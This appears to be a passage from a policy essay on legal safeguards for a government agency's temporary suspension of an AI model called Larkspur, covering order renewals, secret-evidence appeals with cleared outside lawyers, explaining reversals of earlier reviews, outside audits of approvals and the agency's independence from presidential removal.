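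The developer may also argue, as Anthropic did, that rival models can do the same thing. It can't prove this if those models' test results are secret. The agency should therefore run the same test on the leading rival models and show the judge the results.

The 30-day order would expire halfway through the 60-day repair. The agency would have to renew it, and an order that officials can renew without limit isn't really temporary. Requiring new evidence for each renewal would help. The 72-hour limit is more realistic than it sounds, because the agency would be checking one reported danger against earlier test results rather than evaluating the whole model from the beginning.

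An appeal is less useful when the judge can hear only the government's side of the secret evidence. Since 2015, the court that approves foreign intelligence surveillance has been able to reduce this problem by calling on outside lawyers with security clearances to argue against the government's position. A court reviewing Larkspur's suspension could do the same, though it would also need technical experts.

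According to CEPA, the American and British governments both reviewed Fable 5 before its release, but the American government still ordered Anthropic to restrict it three days after launch. An agency must be free to change its mind when new evidence appears, but it should have to explain what is new. Otherwise, passing a review will give a developer little certainty.

All these protections work better for the developer than for the public. The developer can appeal if the agency wrongly suspends Larkspur, but if the agency wrongly approves it in a secret review, people who depend on the power stations won't know there is anything to challenge. An inspector from outside the agency, with a security clearance, could re-examine a random sample of approvals and report serious mistakes to Congress.

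Rasser would also protect the agency from political pressure by giving its leaders fixed terms. That protection weakened on 29 June 2026, when, as Caputo recounts, the Supreme Court ended Congress's power to stop presidents from removing the heads of expert agencies. A president who disliked the decision on Larkspur could probably replace the people who made it. Their successors would still have to give reasons for reversing it, and a court could check those reasons unless Congress exempted the agency from review.
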